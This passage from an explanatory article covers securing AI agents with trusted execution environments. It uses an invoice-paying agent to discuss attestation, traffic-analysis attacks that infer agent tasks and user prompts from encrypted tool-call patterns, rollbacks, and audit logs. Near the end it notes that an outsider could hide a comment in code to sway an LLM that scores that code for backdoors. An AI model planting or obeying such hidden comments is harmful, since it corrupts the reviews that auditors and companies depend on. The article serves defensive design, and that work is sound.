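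A "yes" means that a design addresses the goal, whether or not anyone has tested it. Omega's ratings, for example, rely on isolation that the prototype lacked. Bodea and colleagues also left attacks that impersonate tool servers out of Omega's tests because they consider the design immune to them. The survey nevertheless says the tests showed how easy such attacks are without attestation.

No system fully achieves freshness or side-channel resistance, and a company can't fill the gaps simply by combining systems. For example, Omega runs on AMD processors, while CAEC's shared memory needs Arm's architecture.

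### What the pattern of tool calls reveals

Encryption hides what the invoice agent sends to the bank, but the operator can still see when it contacts the bank and how much data it sends. If the agent connects to the mailbox, the supplier database, the second agent and then the bank, it has probably paid an invoice. If it stops before contacting the bank, the supplier may have failed the check. Over several months, the operator could infer how many invoices the company pays and whether it has started to pay late.

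Forough and colleagues list other things an operator could learn this way, including how many rounds a task took, which agents worked together and how often they searched their stored documents. These details can reveal how a business works even if every message is encrypted.

Several studies have measured how much encrypted traffic reveals to someone watching the network:

- *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave more recognisable patterns than chatbots, because each tool call has its own delay and the calls follow a certain order. Its method, AgentPrint, identified which agent produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect.
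- *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tried to work out which task a group of agents was performing. It also tested observers who saw only some of the connections between the agents and their models.
- *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) reconstructed users' prompts from the websites that a research agent visited and the sizes of the data packets.

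The operator sees the same traffic, and can also watch the disk and the transfers to the GPU. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that traffic analysis needs a trained model for each agent and provider, and gives only probable answers. But an operator who hosts the same agent for months has plenty of time to collect training data.

The invoice agent reveals less than a research agent because it always contacts the same four services. The company can hide most of the rest by collecting approved invoices and paying them at a fixed time each day. It could also send all connections through its own server, so the operator sees only one destination. Running both agents in one virtual machine, as Omega does, keeps their messages off the network. But with a fixed payment time, the operator also knows when to copy the disk for a rollback, so the company needs a separate defence against rollbacks.

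### Evidence for an auditor

Suppose an auditor asks in December whether a payment in June followed the company's rules. Many monitoring tools inspect a program's memory from outside, but a TEE prevents this, as the Confidential Computing Consortium notes. The evidence has to come from inside the TEE or from someone outside the provider:

| Auditor's question | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
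| Which code, model and policy handled the payment? | Attestation report | Whether the code had flaws and the policy was strict enough |
| What did the agent do? | Log of its requests and the policy decisions | Whether an attacker had taken over the program that wrote the log |
| Which software ran the tool? | Signed receipt from the tool's server | Whether the tool's answer was true |
| Who approved the payment? | Signed approval for this account and amount | Whether that person checked the details |
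| Where did the money go? | Bank statement | Whether the company owed it |

Omega supplies the first two. Its log records every task, request to the model, tool call and policy decision, in a format that reveals later changes. Omega returns the relevant entries with each result, so the company can keep its own copy. An attacker who gets into the protected machine can write false entries from then on, a limit that *Airlock* acknowledges for its own log. But the attacker can't change entries that the company has already copied to another server.

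ACLE-MCP can supply the third. For important operations, it requires a receipt that links the request and the permission to the server's attested state and a hash of the result.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats the link between an agent's log and attested code as an open problem, and calls for evidence that an authorized person approved each action. Omega's report covers part of this by connecting a result to the code, model, input and policy. It doesn't show who at the company approved the payment, so the company also has to keep the signed approval.

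An attestation report is also hard to interpret if the code is secret. Suppose another firm runs the second agent and won't show its code to the auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which a language model in a TEE inspects the code and scores it for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. The TEE then signs the score together with a hash of the code, and the code stays private. But the code comes from an outsider, who could hide a comment in it to influence the model. Such a score is better than nothing, but a human reviewer whom both firms trust would be more convincing.

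Forough and colleagues say there is no standard set of evidence for any of this. They also say that the EU's AI Act and DORA, its law on the digital resilience of financial firms, explicitly require protection for data in use. A company should have a lawyer check the text of both laws before it tells a regulator that a TEE satisfies those requirements.

The auditor also needs to know which measurements were on the company's approved list in June. By December, the company will probably have removed some of them because somebody found a flaw. It should therefore store each report with the certificates and approved list that applied on the day of the report.
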